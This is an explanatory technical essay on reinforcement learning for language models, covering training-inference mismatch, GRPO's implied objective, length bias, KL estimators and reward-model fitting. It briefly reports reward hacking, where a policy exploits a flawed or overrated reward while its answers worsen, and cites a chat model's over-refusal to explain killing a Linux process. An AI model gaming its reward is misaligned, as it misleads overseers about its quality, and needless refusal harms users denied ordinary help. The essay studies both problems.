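The factor π_new / π_old measures how much the probability of a token has changed since the model generated it. Adding computers doesn't make a single long answer finish sooner, so developers generate many answers at once and split them into batches, with one update per batch. By the last update, the parameters have changed several times since the answers were generated. Some systems also generate answers while training continues, so several versions of the model may write parts of the same answer.

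The factor π_old / μ_old measures the training-inference mismatch. Inference software uses different low-level routines from training software for speed, and often lower numerical precision. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total.

These differences are usually tiny but occasionally large. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (Zhong, Ling and colleagues, 2026) measured them during training of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The average difference in log-probability was small, but in some batches the largest was close to 1, so one program gave a token about 2.7 times the probability the other did. In one answer from a larger model, the inference software continued "The problem states" with "that", while the training software's top choice was a colon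 and a line break.

Mixture-of-experts models make both problems worse. In these models, a router sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. When two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the router picks, and this affects every later layer. An update can also change the router's choices, so stale data may have been generated by different experts as well as different parameters.

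*Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared a mixture-of-experts model with a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Most disagreements between the training and inference programs were small in both models, but the mixture-of-experts model had many more extreme ones. These became more common as the programs chose different experts at more layers.

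Routing replay reduces this problem by recording the experts used for each token and reusing them during training. The vanilla version replays the experts that the training software chose with the old parameters, which reduces staleness. The rollout version replays the experts that the inference software chose, which also reduces the mismatch between training and inference. Both versions make the first-order approximation more accurate, but they slightly change the policy being optimised, because the model would otherwise choose its own experts.

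### The Qwen experiments

Zheng and colleagues tested these ideas on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, using hundreds of thousands of hours of GPU time. The training set had 4,096 maths problems, and each answer got a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 if not. They measured accuracy on 90 competition problems, each of which the model answered 32 times. To make the mismatch large, they ran the inference software at 8-bit precision and the training software at 16-bit.

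Their baseline method subtracts the group's mean reward, clips large policy changes, and weights each token by its ratio, with a cap on the mismatch correction. It has no value network because they found such networks difficult, if not impossible, to make reliable at scale.

With one update per batch, so that only the mismatch remained, they found:

- The baseline was the most stable version and had the highest accuracy.
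- Without the mismatch correction, training soon collapsed and the model's choices became much less varied.
- Dividing each answer's loss by its length kept training stable but lowered accuracy.
- Rollout routing replay reduced the mismatch but didn't improve accuracy, and it didn't prevent collapse when they removed the correction.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that a token-level objective trains well only if it preserves the first-order approximation. Training collapsed without the correction, which supports this, but the length-normalised version was stable even though its gradient doesn't approximate the gradient of the expected reward, J. A stable run can therefore be optimising something other than J.

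The paper that introduced rollout replay reported benefits from it. Zheng and colleagues suggest that its runs were too short, at no more than 180 steps, and that its higher-precision inference software made the test less demanding.

They then split larger batches into two, four or eight updates. Training then collapsed early unless they used both clipping and routing replay. Vanilla replay worked better with two updates per batch, but rollout replay worked better with four or eight, where vanilla replay could not keep training stable. They suggest that the bias from rollout replay outweighs its benefit when the data is fairly fresh, but not when it is stale. The stable runs reached similar peak accuracy with fresh and stale data, so reusing answers need not lower final performance.

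### Can the mismatch alone cause a collapse?

Rollout routing replay reduced the mismatch in the Qwen experiments but did not eliminate it. Zhong and colleagues eliminated it by building VeXact, inference software that computes exactly the same probabilities as the training software. They compared VeXact with vLLM, a widely used inference program, in runs that used REINFORCE with one update per batch, so neither staleness nor clipping affected the results.

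On a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, the vLLM run improved at first but deteriorated after step 280. Its average training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on held-out competition problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving, reaching a training reward of 0.753 and a held-out score of 0.534. Both runs used the same reward function and training method, so this is strong evidence that rounding differences alone can cause a collapse.

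They then trained the smaller model with GRPO and several updates per batch. With VeXact, the training reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM, they tried two ways of calculating the importance ratio:

- **Recomputation** calculates the old probabilities with the training software, as if that software had written the answers. The reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and fell almost to zero after about step 1,665.
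- **Bypass** uses the probabilities that the inference software recorded when it wrote the answers. The reward fell to about 0.4 but did not reach zero.

Recomputation leaves the mismatch out of the ratio. Bypass includes it, so clipping applies to the combined ratio, and a rounding difference alone can push a token's ratio past the clipping limit.

Zhong and colleagues also suggest that the update improves the policy as the training software calculates it, but the inference software writes the answers with slightly different probabilities. In ten steps on a set of simple maths problems, 17.3 per cent of tokens changed probability in the opposite direction from their advantage, compared with none when using VeXact. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the test was short and didn't measure how much these tokens contributed to the collapse.

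Neither the loss nor the usual measures of policy change were a reliable warning sign of falling reward. With recomputation, the estimated KL divergence stayed nearly flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling. With bypass, the reward fell without a comparable spike in the loss. VeXact also did better in runs with other random seeds and with a Llama model.

### Corrections that remove the drift

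The earlier argument for subtracting a baseline depends on ∇log π averaging to zero over the policy's own actions. When the answers come from another policy, this average is generally not zero, so training can change the probabilities of tokens even when they are equally good.

Suppose a policy in training gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, but the inference software picks the first with probability 0.6. If a sigmoid sets the probabilities, ∇log π is +0.5 for the first token and −0.5 for the second. If both tokens have an advantage of +1, the average update is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.1. Training makes the first token more likely only because the inference software picked it more often. If both advantages were −1, the update would make the first token less likely.

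*Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) removes this drift by subtracting the average of ∇log π under the inference software's probabilities. In the example, the average is 0.1, so the corrected update is zero. Weighting each token by its exact ratio would also give zero. In the paper's experiments, score centering matched or outperformed the leading ratio-based corrections, and developers can combine the two.

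Removing the drift doesn't fully restore the gradient of J, because the remaining terms still use the inference software's probabilities. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show why this matters more for stale data. They trained a 600-million-parameter model on Countdown, a number puzzle, for 40 steps, with three runs per method. One set of runs used 8-bit inference software with up-to-date parameters, and another used inference software that kept its initial parameters.

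| Correction | Accuracy with low precision | Accuracy with stale parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Token ratio, capped at 2 | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Capped ratio and centering | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Training on fresh data, without low precision or stale parameters, raised the model's accuracy from 8.2 to 46.5 per cent. Score centering therefore corrected the effect of low precision almost completely, but not the effect of stale parameters.

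The rounding differences stayed at about 2 per cent per token throughout training. The error from stale parameters grew about a hundredfold because each biased update moved the policy further from the one that had generated the answers, which made the next update more biased.

Li, Zhou and Lan combine centering for the mismatch with clipping for staleness. They also copy the current parameters to the inference software when a few large ratios begin to dominate the batch. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this reached 51.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 57.6 per cent for fresh data and 0.5 per cent for capped ratios alone. Each run needed only one copy in 40 steps.

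Without copying, two of the three runs ended below their starting accuracy and gave answers of only about 26 tokens. The KL divergence still looked normal because it was measured on the old policy's text, and the new policy had shifted towards tokens that almost never appear there. Reweighting that text can't supply the missing data.

### Which corrections preserve the objective?

Yu and colleagues point out that even the exact token ratio corrects only the choice of the next token given the text so far, not how often that text occurs. The ratio can also be very large for a few tokens, which makes the gradient noisy, so most methods cap or discard extreme ratios and accept some bias.

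A fixed cap puts most of this bias on unlikely tokens. Suppose the training software gives a token odds three times as high as the inference software does. If the token's probability in the training software is 0.9, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1.2, but if it is 0.1, the ratio is 2.8. A cap of 2 affects only the unlikely token, although the odds differ by the same factor in both cases. Yu and colleagues instead limit how much the odds can differ, which gives a looser cap for unlikely tokens and a tighter one for likely tokens.

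Three mixture-of-experts models were trained on school maths problems and tested on five sets of problems, with three runs per method. The table gives average accuracy.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9% | 35.2% | 67.8% |
| No correction | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| Exact token ratio | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| Token ratio, capped at 2 | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
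| Limit on the disagreement in odds | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

Their method had the highest average on every model, but it led the next-best method by less than 1 percentage point each time, so the ranking is uncertain. All three models also improved without any correction, so a mismatch doesn't always cause a collapse.

A poor correction can be worse than none. When Yu and colleagues tightened the fixed cap to 1.13, Qwen1.5-MoE's accuracy fell to 8.9 per cent, far below its starting level, even though the cap affected about as many tokens as their own method did.

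The main options affect the objective in different ways:

| Method | Effect on the objective |
|---|---|
| Identical calculations in both programs | Removes the mismatch without bias, but slows generation |
| One update per batch with current parameters | Removes staleness without bias, but uses more computation |
| Exact ratio for the whole answer | Gives the gradient of J on average, but with too much noise for long answers |
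| Exact token ratio | Corrects the next token, but not the distribution of the text before it |
| Capped token ratio | Reduces noise, but gives too little weight to some tokens that the inference software wrote too rarely |
| Score centering | Removes the drift, but not the other errors |
| Discarding mismatched answers | Optimises the reward only on the answers that remain |
| Routing replay | Makes the approximation more accurate for a policy with fixed experts |

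Discarding answers can also remove long ones more often than short ones. If each token has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failing the test, and one failure rules out the answer, the filter removes about 10 per cent of 1,000-token answers and 63 per cent of 10,000-token answers. Even so, Zhong and colleagues found that capping token ratios and discarding badly mismatched answers brought results close to VeXact's. But without VeXact for comparison, developers would have had to choose the thresholds largely by trial and error.

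### What a collapse says about alignment

*LongCat-Next* (2026), a report by Meituan's LongCat team on a model that handles text, images and audio, describes how training can collapse. During training on image understanding, the model's choices became more random as the mismatch grew. Garbled tokens appeared in its answers, and training on those answers made such tokens more common in later ones. The effect was worst in long answers. To counter it, the team discarded answers that were unusually random or contained a token with a large mismatch.

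In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, the falling reward correctly showed that the model was getting worse at maths, so the failure was that optimising the loss didn't optimise the reward. If a model exploits a flawed reward, its reward typically rises while its answers get worse by the standard people care about. A falling reward alone doesn't show that the reward is flawed or that the model has developed a goal of its own.

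Fixing the software doesn't bring the reward closer to what people want, and it may make training on a flawed reward more effective. The same faults could also undermine training meant to make a model honest or harmless, even if the reward were perfect. The controlled experiments here didn't test that kind of training, since they used maths problems and number puzzles with checkable answers. A developer who sees a model's behaviour deteriorate during it would need to check the probabilities from both programs, as well as the reward, before deciding what had gone wrong.

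## What do group-normalised losses maximise?

When every answer is either right or wrong, J is the success rate averaged over prompts. GRPO maximises a different objective because it divides by the spread of rewards within each group of answers, which weights some prompts more than others. Many implementations change the objective further by dividing by answer length or adding a KL penalty to the loss. These effects remain even when every answer comes from the current version of the policy.

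### How GRPO handles right-or-wrong answers

GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score from the answer's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If right answers score 1, wrong ones score 0 and a share m of the group is right, the mean is m and the standard deviation is √(m(1 − m)). A right answer's advantage is then √((1 − m)/m), and a wrong answer's is −√(m/(1 − m)). If 4 answers out of 16 are right, each right one gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, it gets +3.87 and the others get −0.26 each. The advantages always sum to zero, which is why the printed loss can stay near zero.

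Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the expected gradient, but dividing by the standard deviation does, because the divisor differs between prompts. Two groups of researchers independently worked out what GRPO then maximises: Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, and Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*

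### Where the arcsine comes from

Let p be the policy's success rate on one prompt. In a large group, m is close to p. By the log-derivative trick, the average of (score − p) · ∇log π is ∇p, the gradient of the success rate. GRPO divides this by the standard deviation, so its expected update is

∇p / √(p(1 − p))

The derivative of 2 arcsin √p is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so by the chain rule the update is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. This function rises from 0 at p = 0 to π at p = 1, and is steepest near both ends. GRPO performs gradient ascent on the average of 2 arcsin √p across the prompts in the training set.

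This result assumes large groups, fresh data with one update per batch, no clipping and no KL penalty. It also treats each answer as a single action and doesn't divide the loss by the answer's length.

The same reasoning applies to other methods. The leave-one-out method subtracts the mean score of the other answers in the group from each answer's score and doesn't divide by anything. Its expected update is exactly ∇p for any group of two or more, so it maximises the success rate itself. Rejection sampling discards the wrong answers and averages ∇log π over the right ones. In large groups its expected update is ∇p/p, which is the gradient of log p.

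The table shows how much weight each method gives to ∇p.

| Success rate on the prompt | Leave-one-out | GRPO | Rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 7.1 | 50 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.98 | 1 | 7.1 | 1.0 |

The size of an update depends on both these weights and ∇p, which itself varies with p. If the success rate is a sigmoid of a single parameter, ∇p is p(1 − p), which is small near 0 and 1. The leave-one-out update for a prompt with a 2 per cent success rate is then 8 per cent as large as for a prompt with a 50 per cent success rate. With GRPO it is 28 per cent as large, and with rejection sampling it is almost twice as large. GRPO therefore gives hard prompts more influence than leave-one-out does, but its largest updates still come from prompts that the model solves about half the time.

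Small groups weaken this emphasis on hard prompts. At a success rate of 2 per cent, 72 per cent of groups of 16 contain no right answer, so GRPO learns nothing from them. Davis and Recht give an exact formula for finite groups. With 16 answers, it gives a weight of about 3.6 at a success rate of 2 per cent, compared with 7.1 in very large groups, and 1.9 at 50 per cent. The harder prompt gets 1.9 times the weight of the easier one, instead of 3.6 times. GRPO software also adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, and a larger constant brings the objective closer to the plain success rate.

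### Is the weighting a defect?

Suppose a training set has two prompts and we compare two policies.

| | Success on prompt 1 | Success on prompt 2 | Average success rate | Sum of 2 arcsin √p | Sum of log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 2.06 | −4.42 |
| Policy B | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 2.21 | −3.00 |

Moving from policy A to policy B would raise the surrogate that GRPO maximises but lower the average reward, J. Exact gradients and unlimited data would not remove this gap between loss and reward.

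The gap matters only when raising the success rate on one prompt means lowering it on another. All three functions increase with p, so on a single prompt they rank policies in the same order. If the model can reach a success rate of 1 on every prompt, they also have the same best policy. Davis and Recht compare choosing among these functions to choosing between two standard losses for classifiers, which often lead to similar results. They see no general reason to prefer any of these functions to the success rate itself, and expect the best choice to vary by task.

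Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, treat dividing by the standard deviation as an error and call its effect a "difficulty bias". They are right if the aim is to maximise average success on a fixed set of prompts. But that average depends on how many easy and hard prompts the developers happened to collect. A developer who cares more about going from 2 to 10 per cent on a hard problem than from 50 to 60 per cent on an easier one could reasonably choose policy B.

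GRPO is an odd way to express that preference, though, because it gives the same weight to a success rate of 0.98 as to one of 0.02. The arcsine transformation makes the noise in an estimated success rate roughly the same at every level. Thrampoulidis and colleagues suggest that this could help training, but nobody has established that it does. They also cite a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues in which the leave-one-out method was competitive with GRPO. The weighting is therefore best regarded as a design choice. GRPO doesn't directly optimise average accuracy, which is relevant to developers who report that figure.

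### How dividing by length favours long mistakes

The original GRPO loss also divides each answer's total loss by its number of tokens. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so this is the same as dividing the answer's advantage by its length.

| Answer | Advantage | Tokens | Advantage divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and short | +1 | 100 | +0.0100 |
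| Right and long | +1 | 400 | +0.0025 |
| Wrong and long | −1 | 400 | −0.0025 |
| Wrong and short | −1 | 100 | −0.0100 |

The loss favours short right answers over long ones, and it discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. A model that can't solve a problem can therefore lower its penalty by writing more, although the reward function scores every wrong answer 0.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, wrote longer and longer answers during training. Many people took this as evidence that it was learning to reason at greater length. Liu and colleagues argue that the length bias may also have made the answers longer.

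Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right", is a corrected version of GRPO. It divides by a constant, such as the maximum answer length, and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. This gives the leave-one-out gradient up to a constant factor, so Dr. GRPO performs gradient ascent on the average success rate.

To test the correction, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition maths problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Under both methods, answers grew longer as the reward rose, so the bias doesn't explain all the growth. But GRPO's answers kept growing after the reward had largely stopped improving, while Dr. GRPO limited this further growth. On five maths benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter and its accuracy was similar. A Llama model with extra maths pretraining showed the same pattern.

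Dr. GRPO removes both divisions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length. Still, the length bias should make wrong answers in particular longer, and the paper reports this result. The correction mainly saved tokens in these tests. In the Qwen team's larger experiments, dividing by length also lowered accuracy.

Some PPO code has the same problem as GRPO. Liu and colleagues examined five popular open-source implementations and found that all five divided by answer length, although PPO's published objective does not. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same fixed length, so the division is harmless.

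Hugging Face's default is to divide by the total number of tokens in the batch, which gives every token in that batch equal weight. But this total varies between batches, so a token counts for less in a batch of long answers. Dividing by a constant avoids this.

### Training for one success in K attempts

Developers often evaluate models with Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K answers is right. This is a sensible measure when a user can cheaply check the answers, for example by running tests on code. All K answers are wrong with probability (1 − p)^K, so

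Pass@K = 1 − (1 − p)^K

The gradient of Pass@K is K(1 − p)^(K−1) · ∇p. The factor (1 − p)^(K−1) is the probability that the other K − 1 attempts all fail, which is the only case where an extra right answer helps. With K = 8, a prompt's weight is 6.9 at a success rate of 0.02, but only 0.06 at 0.50. In the earlier example, average Pass@8 is 0.57 for policy A and 0.78 for policy B, although A is more likely to be right on a single attempt.

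One way to train for Pass@K is to estimate this gradient directly. The learner samples more than K answers and weights each one's leave-one-out advantage by the estimated chance that K − 1 of the others would all be wrong. Thrampoulidis and colleagues prove that this estimate of the gradient is unbiased. If a group of 16 contains 10 right answers and 6 wrong ones, any 7 of the others must include a right one, so every weight is zero and the prompt has no effect on an update for Pass@8.

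Another method, from Chen and colleagues (2025), adjusts GRPO's advantages instead. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that, in large groups, this method performs gradient ascent on (2/K) arcsin √(Pass@K), so it relates to Pass@K as GRPO does to the success rate.

Pass@K training can neglect prompts that the model solves fairly often but not reliably. Chen and colleagues therefore mixed the adjusted advantages with GRPO's usual ones, relying more on the usual ones for hard prompts. In most cases the mixture is close to simply multiplying GRPO's advantages by 1 − m. This gives the objective

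arcsin √p + √(p(1 − p))

Thrampoulidis and colleagues interpret the second term as a regulariser, which discourages the model from fitting its training data too closely. This term is largest when the model is right half the time, but the whole objective is still highest at p = 1. They note that the developers of Kimi 1.5, a language model, achieved a similar effect by sampling each problem in proportion to its failure rate.

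### The maximum-likelihood alternative

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the natural target for right-or-wrong tasks is the average of log p. Maximising it is the same as minimising cross-entropy, with p as the probability of the correct label. The logarithm also has a simple relation to Pass@K:

∇log p = ∇Pass@1 + ½ ∇Pass@2 + ⅓ ∇Pass@3 + …

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the success rate, which is Pass@1, so it keeps only the first term. The paper's basic estimator, which is the same as rejection sampling, averages ∇log π over the correct answers and skips prompts that have none. With N answers per prompt, its expected value is exactly the first N terms. Sampling more answers therefore brings the objective closer to log p, as well as reducing noise. At a success rate of 0.02, the weight on ∇p is 13.8 with 16 answers and approaches 50 as the number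 of answers grows.

The practical version, MaxRL, also learns from wrong answers. It subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides the result by that mean, whereas GRPO divides by the standard deviation. This takes a one-line change to existing code.

The paper first tested MaxRL on image classification, where it could also train directly on cross-entropy. With enough samples, MaxRL closely matched cross-entropy training, while REINFORCE made almost no progress from a low initial success rate. The paper then compared the methods on tasks without a usable derivative:

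- **Mazes.** A small network trained for 9,000 steps on a supply of a million different mazes. MaxRL with 4 attempts per maze did better than the leave-one-out method with 128, and MaxRL with 16 did better than GRPO with 128.
- **School maths.** A 360-million-parameter model trained for up to 50 passes over a fixed set of problems. The other methods improved faster at first and reached their best single-attempt accuracy after about 10 passes. MaxRL overtook them after about 30 and kept more of the model's ability to find a right answer in many attempts.
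- **Competition maths.** Qwen models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters trained on about 50,000 problems, with 16 answers to each. MaxRL's single-attempt accuracy was similar to GRPO's or better on four benchmarks. In seven of eight comparisons, its Pass@K was higher than both GRPO's and the original model's.

For a user with a perfect checker, the last result meant that MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to reach the same Pass@K. A user without one gets only the smaller gain in single-attempt accuracy. The paper also conjectures that GRPO's extra weight on very easy prompts contributes to its decline in Pass@K, but does not test this.

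Giving rare successes so much weight makes the checker's errors more harmful. Suppose a model can't solve a certain problem, but the checker wrongly accepts 2 per cent of its answers. The measured success rate is then 0.02, and a log objective gives that prompt a weight of up to 50, compared with 1 for the leave-one-out method. The log objective amplifies these false successes just as it would amplify rare real ones. MaxRL in its current form also requires right-or-wrong rewards, so it can't be applied directly to a reward model's continuous scores.

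### When the KL penalty has the wrong gradient

With a KL penalty, the intended objective is J − β · KL, where β sets the penalty's strength. The KL is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's answers, where π and π_ref are the probabilities of an answer under the policy and the reference model. There are too many possible answers to sum over, so implementations estimate the KL from the sampled tokens. GRPO adds this estimate to the loss and differentiates it.

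Differentiating a KL estimate computed from fixed samples usually gives the wrong gradient, as Tang and Munos (2025) show in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. Changing the policy changes both the log-ratio for each token and how often each token occurs, but this method captures only the change in the log-ratio. Policy-gradient methods exist because the same problem arises when differentiating expected reward.

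Three estimates are common. If ℓ stands for log(π/π_ref) at the sampled token, they are K1 = ℓ, K2 = ℓ²/2 and K3 = ℓ + π_ref/π − 1. Suppose a policy chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the reference model gives each 0.5, and a sigmoid sets the policy's probabilities. The averages are:

| | Value | Gradient from differentiating it |
|---|---|---|
| True KL | 0.368 | 0.198 |
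| K1 | 0.368 | 0 |
| K2 | 0.285 | 0.198 |
| K3 | 0.368 | 0.400 |

K1 has the right value, but its gradient is ∇log π, which averages zero over the policy's own tokens, so it adds noise to training without holding the policy near the reference model. K2 has the wrong value but the right gradient. K3, which GRPO uses, has the right value, but its gradient is that of the KL with the policy and the reference model swapped. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same three results. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes an estimate with K3's value and K2's gradient, though it notes that K2's gradient is also biased on stale data.

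Swapping the two distributions in the KL penalty changes the best policy. For example, if two answers have rewards of 1 and 0, the reference model picks each half the time, and β = 0.1, then the best policy under the intended penalty gives the worse answer about once in 22,000 attempts. Under the swapped penalty, it gives the worse answer about once in 21 attempts, because the swapped KL strongly penalises a policy for rarely giving an answer that the reference model often gives.

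Long answers add another error. An early token affects which tokens come later, and therefore how far the rest of the answer departs from the reference model. A loss that treats each token separately leaves out this effect, so even K2 gives only part of the gradient when applied this way.

The solution is to subtract K1 from the reward and treat it as a constant during differentiation. The policy gradient then handles it like any other reward and, with fresh data, gives the correct gradient for the whole answer. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared this with the alternatives by training 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on maths problems.

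| Estimate and where it goes | Correct gradient on fresh data? | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Yes | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | No | Unstable in several runs |
| K3 in the reward | No | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss, as in GRPO | No | Stable |

K1 in the reward gave better results than K3 in the loss. For a Qwen model with β = 0.05, accuracy was 6 per cent higher in relative terms on maths tests and 19 per cent higher on science questions outside the training domain. For a Llama model, the gains were 16 per cent on maths and 4 per cent on science. But penalties with the same β can differ in strength. In the two-token example, K3 pulls the policy back about twice as hard as the true KL does. Smaller values of β worked better in these experiments, so a difference in strength could explain part of the gap.

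Shah and colleagues also trained models on stale data, where none of the four versions of the penalty has the correct gradient. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both stabilised runs that were unstable without one. A penalty can therefore be useful even when it doesn't optimise the stated objective.

Many developers who use automatic checkers now omit the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues justify this by pointing out that a rule-based checker works equally well wherever the policy moves. A reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it was trained on, so the penalty helps keep the policy where the scores are reliable. Using the K1 estimator in the loss would not provide that protection, even though the logged KL would be correct on average.

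## What changes when the reward is fitted to people's preferences?

When the reward comes from a network fitted to people's choices, a rising return no longer shows that the policy is doing what people want. The network can score almost every answer in its data correctly and still be badly wrong about answers that training then makes common. Its scores also depend on assumptions about how people choose, and those assumptions can be wrong even with unlimited data. Improving the learning algorithm fixes neither problem and can make the results worse.

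### The Bradley-Terry loss

A reward model has to turn choices between pairs of answers into a score for each answer. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry model of choice, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a positive strength and assumes that people pick an answer with a probability equal to its share of the pair's combined strength. If each strength is written as e^r, where r is the answer's score, then

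P(answer 1 preferred) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

This is the sigmoid of the difference in scores. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising the average negative logarithm of this probability. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the resulting loss for one pair:

L = log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen))

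The loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points more than the rejected one, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points less. This is the cross-entropy loss from classification, with the person's choice as the label.

The formula makes strong assumptions about people. It gives each answer a single score, so preferences can't be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. The odds also multiply. If people choose A over B 75 per cent of the time (odds of 3 to 1) and B over C 75 per cent of the time, the formula implies that they choose A over C 90 per cent of the time (9 to 1). It also assumes that everyone shares the same scores, so it treats disagreement between two people as noise.

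The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. This is harmless when each episode is a single answer, because the constant doesn't change which answers are better than average. The constant does matter for longer tasks, as a later example shows.

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which it gives the chosen answer the higher score. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, report that accuracy often peaks at 60 to 75 per cent. Some of the shortfall may come from inconsistency in people's choices. If two answers' true scores differ by 1, people choose the better one only 73 per cent of the time, so even a perfect reward model would agree with them only that often.

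### Objective mismatch

Lambert and Calandra use the term "objective mismatch" for the assumption that improving one part of this process improves the others. The term comes from model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to predict how its environment responds to actions and then plans with those predictions. The agent is trained to predict accurately, but the designer wants a high return.

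Suppose the cleaning robot learns to predict where each movement will take it, and its predictions are right 99 per cent of the time. If the remaining errors all concern the kitchen door, the robot may never plan a route to the kitchen and so miss the 4 points there. It would score higher with a less accurate model that was right about the door.

Training on preferences involves a reward model, a policy and an evaluation of the finished system, and better results on one may not mean better results on the others. Lambert and Calandra discuss each link between them.

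- **Reward model and policy.** A reward model that makes it easy to reach a high score isn't necessarily one whose scores match later evaluations. Developers often search for settings that make the reward rise steadily, which can favour the wrong kind of reward model.
- **Reward model and evaluation.** Training maximises agreement with one set of recorded choices, but the finished system serves other people with other requests.
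- **Policy and evaluation.** Lambert and Calandra think this link contributes least to the problem, but it is where the problem is easiest to see, because developers can plot the reward against evaluation scores during training.

In the older setting, a designer can use the environment's true reward to see when a more accurate model leads to worse behaviour, but a chatbot's environment provides no true reward to check against.

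*The Alignment Ceiling* is a position paper, and its evidence is mainly known faults in released models. For example, a Llama 2 chat model refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program. Lambert is more cautious in his textbook, where he says it is inaccurate to blame the training method for such cases, because the developers' data guidelines set the balance between safety and usefulness, and the instructions given to the deployed model also affect its behaviour.

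### How a small average error can mislead the policy

A reward model can have a tiny average error, and a policy trained on it can still go badly wrong. Suppose every answer to a prompt deserves a score of 0, and the reward model scores them all correctly except one odd answer, which it gives a 10. If the reference model writes that answer once in 10,000 attempts, the mean squared error on the reference model's answers is 0.0001 × 10² = 0.01. Only about one pair of answers in 5,000 would contain the odd one, so a typical test set might not include it.

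The policy then maximises the average score minus β times its KL divergence from the reference model. At the best policy, r − β · log(π/π_ref) must have the same value for every answer, since otherwise shifting a little probability towards an answer with a higher value would improve the objective. Solving for π gives

π(answer) ∝ π_ref(answer) · e^(r/β)

With β = 1, the odd answer's weight is 0.0001 × e¹⁰ = 2.2, while all the other answers together have a weight of about 1. The odd answer's probability is therefore 2.2/3.2 = 0.69.

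| Penalty weight, β | Probability of the odd answer | Mean squared error on the policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 69 |
| 0.5 | Over 0.9999 | 100 |

The reward model is the same in every row, but its average error rises from 0.01 to 100 because the policy more often gives the odd answer, which the reward model scores wrongly. The change is abrupt, since halving β from 2 to 1 makes the odd answer 47 times more common.

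If the odd answer's true score were −10, the error before training would still be only 0.04. The policy would be the same, because it depends only on the reward model's scores. But with β = 1, the average true score would fall from about 0 to −6.9.

Training pushes the policy toward answers that the reward model overrates, just as a greedy policy tends to pick overestimated actions. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) likewise warn in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that a reward function can be accurate on its training data and still fail to produce good behaviour. As with value functions, a limit on the largest error would give a guarantee, but the average error over recorded pairs is a poor guide to the largest.

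### Does accuracy predict a better policy?

Whether a more accurate reward model produces a better policy depends partly on how the developer uses it. In best-of-N sampling, the language model generates N answers and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. Only the ranking of the answers affects this choice, and Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method.

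Policy gradients also depend on how far apart the scores are. Suppose a policy nearly always writes answer A or answer B, and rarely writes answer C. A reward model that scores them 0.50, 0.49 and −1 could have the ranking right, but the gradient would barely favor A over B. The gap to C wouldn't help, because the policy hardly ever writes C.

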